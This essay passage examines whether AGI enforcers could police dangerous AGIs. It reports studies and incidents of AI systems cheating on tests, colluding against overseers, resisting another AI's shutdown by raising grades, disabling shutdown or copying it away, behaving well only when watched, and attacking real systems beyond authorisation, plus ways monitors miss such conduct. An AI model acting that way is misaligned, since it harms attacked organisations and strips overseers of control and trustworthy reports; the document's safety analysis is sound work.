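Goertzel and Pitt doubted in 2012 that anyone could verify a ban on AGI. Nuclear tests have large physical effects that other countries can observe from far away, but a secret AGI project would be much harder to discover. They also warned that a ban some countries violated could be worse than none, because it might move the research to governments that cared less about ethics.

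More recent proposals start with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Alternatively, mechanisms on the chips could confirm their location remotely. The visits have a good precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left (AMC Insights, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

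However, counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, and an inspector who looks inside the computers may learn much more than the treaty requires. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that arms control is so rare because the access that would expose cheating can also expose secrets that an adversary could exploit, and War on the Rocks applies this explanation to AI. Some arms-control agreements also depend on each side accepting that it is vulnerable to the other. A country that hopes to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has less reason to accept that vulnerability.

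Shulman's AI inspectors might protect a country's secrets during inspections, because they would have access to every secret but could report only violations. A country could also erase an AI inspector after each visit, whereas human inspectors can't forget what they have seen. Cryptography may also limit what inspections reveal. Lawfare describes techniques by which one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it had run the right program on the right data. The other country would see only the result, which could be as short as "no violation" if the program were an AI inspector.

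Sceptics say such privacy-preserving verification is not yet robust, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which itself argues that a slowdown is feasible.

Both countries would also have to trust the inspector. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Shulman said it is currently very difficult to be sure that an AI from another country has no hidden loyalties. Its makers could train it to behave normally until it received a secret password. Sharing the program and its full history would help, but people have deliberately inserted vulnerabilities even into software whose code is public. The country with the better AI might also refuse to hand it over for examination, since that would give away its advantage in the negotiations.

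An inspector that can only report cannot stop a dangerous AGI by itself. When a country violates nuclear agreements, others respond with sanctions or military force. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an agency for AI would need much tighter and swifter control, perhaps with authority to use cyber weapons or even nuclear ones. Such an agency, they say, would in effect be a world government for containing AI, and they think only a spectacular AI accident could win support for it.

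The countries would have to detect the violation, agree on what it meant and act before the rogue caught up. In the illustration above, a hundredfold lead gives them about seven months if the rogue's capability doubles every month, but only a week if it doubles every day. Against the faster rogue, inspectors would need to find the undeclared data centre before anyone switched it on.

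## Whether the enforcers would stay on humanity's side

AGIs that can find and stop a dangerous AGI could do great harm if they went wrong. They might all have the same defect, side with the AIs they should be watching, or attack the wrong target. Even if they worked perfectly, someone could misuse them.

### Shared flaws

Suppose five enforcers decide by majority, and each has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least three enforcers have one is

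10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

If all five share one design, they are all flawed or all sound, and the chance is 0.1, the same as for a single enforcer.

Real enforcers would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in a fraction c of cases one common cause decides whether all of them are flawed or none is, and that in the remaining cases their flaws are independent. The chance of a flawed majority is then:

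| Common cause (c) | Five enforcers | Eleven enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even a small common cause doubles the risk for five enforcers, and adding more enforcers cannot bring it below 0.1 × c. If each enforcer is more likely to be flawed than sound, adding more increases the risk. For example, if each independently has a 60% chance of being flawed, the chance of a flawed majority is 68% with five enforcers and 75% with eleven. However, three enforcers with three different flaws might not support the same harmful act.

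Models from different developers have a lot in common because they learn from much of the same human writing and developers train them to give answers that people like. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested, from six American and Chinese developers, sometimes broke their instructions to prevent another AI's shutdown.

But models from different developers can also behave differently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. Seeing a teammate cheat successfully made cheating more common in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and after seeing a teammate's cheat it reported the faulty task in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude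 model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It may therefore be hard to know in advance which developer's enforcers could be trusted.

### Flaws that spread

Enforcers' flaws may be independent at first but stop being so once the enforcers work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used the same OpenAI model. In the tasks, one of the tests that checked the agents' programs was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

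When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. If the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. If it contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

One experiment is especially relevant to enforcement because it included an AI reviewer. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. An enforcer that caught a dangerous AGI might similarly spread that AGI's method by letting others see it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

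Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, but 82% did if it showed the cheat had been accepted. Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

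An AGI with values compatible with human ones might not treat a passing grade as permission to cheat. The agents were also in an unusual position, since no honest program could pass and they had seen a teammate's cheating program pass. But enforcers could come under similar pressure if their owners rewarded them for closing cases and they could not close some of them honestly.

### Leaving the problem to others

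Well-behaved AGIs in a large police force might each assume a problem was somebody else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that all used the same model. In each team, one agent managed the project and the other eight each wrote part of a program.

In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the share of cases the program caught showed how much weight its makers gave to safety.

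With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. But in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

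On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where the same differences consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

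Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. This weakens the case for having AGIs police one another. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole system and had the authority to change anyone's work.

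A community of enforcers could similarly make one AGI responsible for each threat. But the more authority this AGI had over the others, the more damage it could do if it were flawed. The experiments tested only Claude models with conflicting goals, so other AGIs might divide responsibility better.

### Collusion

AIs collude when they cooperate against the people they should serve, for instance when one AI protects another that it is supposed to monitor. Hall hoped that competition among many kinds of AGI would favour good behaviour. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he looked for traits that would survive competition and make AGIs treat people well, such as guaranteed honesty and long planning horizons. He also included self-interest, because a community can't easily punish or reward an AGI that doesn't care what happens to itself.

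Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that competition favours AGIs that appear cooperative but act selfishly when they can get away with it. Cooperation also works best between parties of similar power, so AGIs might cooperate with each other and still exploit humans, who would be too weak to retaliate. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research in which people who felt powerful tended to devalue the less powerful and ignore social norms. They expect an AGI to let others inspect it only while it needs them more than they need it.

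AGIs might exploit people legally. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe AGIs that respect people's property rights but trick them into a series of trades that leaves them with almost nothing. Enforcers that dealt only with theft and violence would not stop this. To stop it, Hall's moral AGIs would have to care about people for their own sake, which depends on internal constraints.

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that sufficiently intelligent systems would act together even if people tried to set them against each other. Drexler disagrees. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of his earlier report on Comprehensive AI Services, he argues that designers can create conditions in which collusion fails:

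| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Effect of defectors | A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin the conspiracy |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two AIs can communicate | Information flows through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Made once and hard to observe |
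| Knowledge | The AIs all know their circumstances | The AIs lack this knowledge |

Drexler's argument is mainly about AIs that answer questions. Some propose answers and others look for mistakes, so a single honest critic might expose a deception. He points out that designers have good reason to build systems this way anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers.

Enforcers would find it harder to meet these conditions because they have to act repeatedly and share information about suspects, and may need a coalition to stop a powerful AGI. The mutual inspection that Goertzel and Pitt recommended would help honest AGIs discover a traitor, but it would also help conspirators check that they could rely on each other. One partial solution is to separate the AIs that judge from those that act. The judges could work under Drexler's conditions, and the others would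 intervene only when several judges agreed. This process would take time, which the enforcers might not have in a fast takeoff.

The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Drexler depends partly on whether AGIs need to communicate to cooperate. If each could predict what the others would decide, they might coordinate without communicating. Drexler's last condition would make this harder by limiting what the AIs know about their situation. But an enforcer can't police the world's AGIs without knowing a lot about them.

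Developers have already failed to keep AI agents apart. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted several days, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that sent investigators to OpenAI. Shivam (2026) reported in the newspaper *Business Standard* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 eventually took part in the attack. The large number of agents did not prevent collusion, because the attack did not need all of them.

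*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested something closer to a watcher protecting the AI it watches. Researchers gave models routine tasks, such as grading another AI's work or deleting files from a server. The models learned about their past dealings with the other AI and could see that doing the task properly would lead to its shutdown. Without being told to protect it, some raised its grades, disabled the shutdown process, or copied the AI to another server. Others appeared to comply only when they expected to be monitored. Rates of such behavior reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other AI had been cooperative.

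Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' group, warns that an AI monitor with this tendency might be reluctant to report failures or recommend a shutdown. It does not claim that the models had any genuine intent. In a later replication, four models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown, which suggests that they were not showing a special loyalty to other machines. They would still make poor monitors if they were lenient toward colleagues, whether human or AI.

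### Acting on a mistake

An enforcer with good values and no accomplices could still misunderstand its situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

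Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they acted recklessly to complete their tasks. One model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

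The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond their tasks. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But people might well instruct an enforcer to carry one out.

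Anthropic tested a new AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. An enforcer's supervisor should therefore check the facts for itself rather than rely on the enforcer's account.

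Clearer orders could also help. None of the instructions listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, the model that had assumed it had permission went ahead much less often. People could require an enforcer to get a warrant naming its target, except perhaps in a takeoff too fast for anyone to review the warrant.

### Who commands the enforcers

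Whoever issued the warrants would have enormous power. Enforcers have to be able to defeat any other AI, so their commander might face no effective opposition. An unjust ruler today depends on soldiers and police who may refuse an order, but a perfectly obedient enforcer would not.

Even a safely designed enforcer could be abused for as long as somebody commands it. If the chance of serious abuse were 1% a year, the total risk would be about 39% over 50 years and 87% over the 200 years that Goertzel allowed his AGI Nanny. The people who order a pivotal act might also keep control of the AGI afterwards.

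Laws could limit who may command the enforcer and for what purposes. But if the enforcer always obeyed its operator, it would also obey an operator who broke those laws. Its designers could make it refuse illegal orders, but it could then refuse legitimate corrections too. Several governments could each control their own enforcers so that none had a monopoly. They would then have to agree on which AGIs were dangerous, and each might protect its own AGIs.

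Drexler would divide the work. AIs would propose competing plans, people would choose one with advice from other AIs, and specialised agents would carry it out while further AIs monitored the results. This would prevent any one AI from controlling the whole process, but the people who chose the plans could still abuse their position.

*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* argues for an AGI with no central owner. Its author, Goertzel, leads a team building Hyperon, a system that could run on many ordinary computers around the world, coordinated through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. He argues that companies put shareholders first and states their own dominance, whereas a decentralised network would pursue a blend of its participants' aims. He expects the network to stay ahead of breakaway copies because someone could copy the software but not the whole network, with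 its constantly updated shared knowledge. The network's many members could also watch for attacks and share repairs.

Goertzel acknowledges several weaknesses. A government might rebuild the network's advantages for itself. An AGI with only a tenth of the network's general intelligence might help terrorists make a catastrophic biological weapon. The wealthiest participants could also take over the network's governance, especially if voting power depended on how much each had invested. He proposes giving weight to participants' reputations and setting constitutional limits on what the network can do, but says the problem remains unsolved.

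Decentralised ownership would not protect the network against shared flaws either. If every computer ran Hyperon, a flaw in its design could affect all of them, no matter how many people owned them. The shared knowledge that is supposed to keep the network ahead could also spread a harmful practice, as the shared record did in Vaid's experiments. Using several independent designs would reduce both risks, but it might also make it harder for the AGIs to share what they had learned, which could reduce the network's lead.
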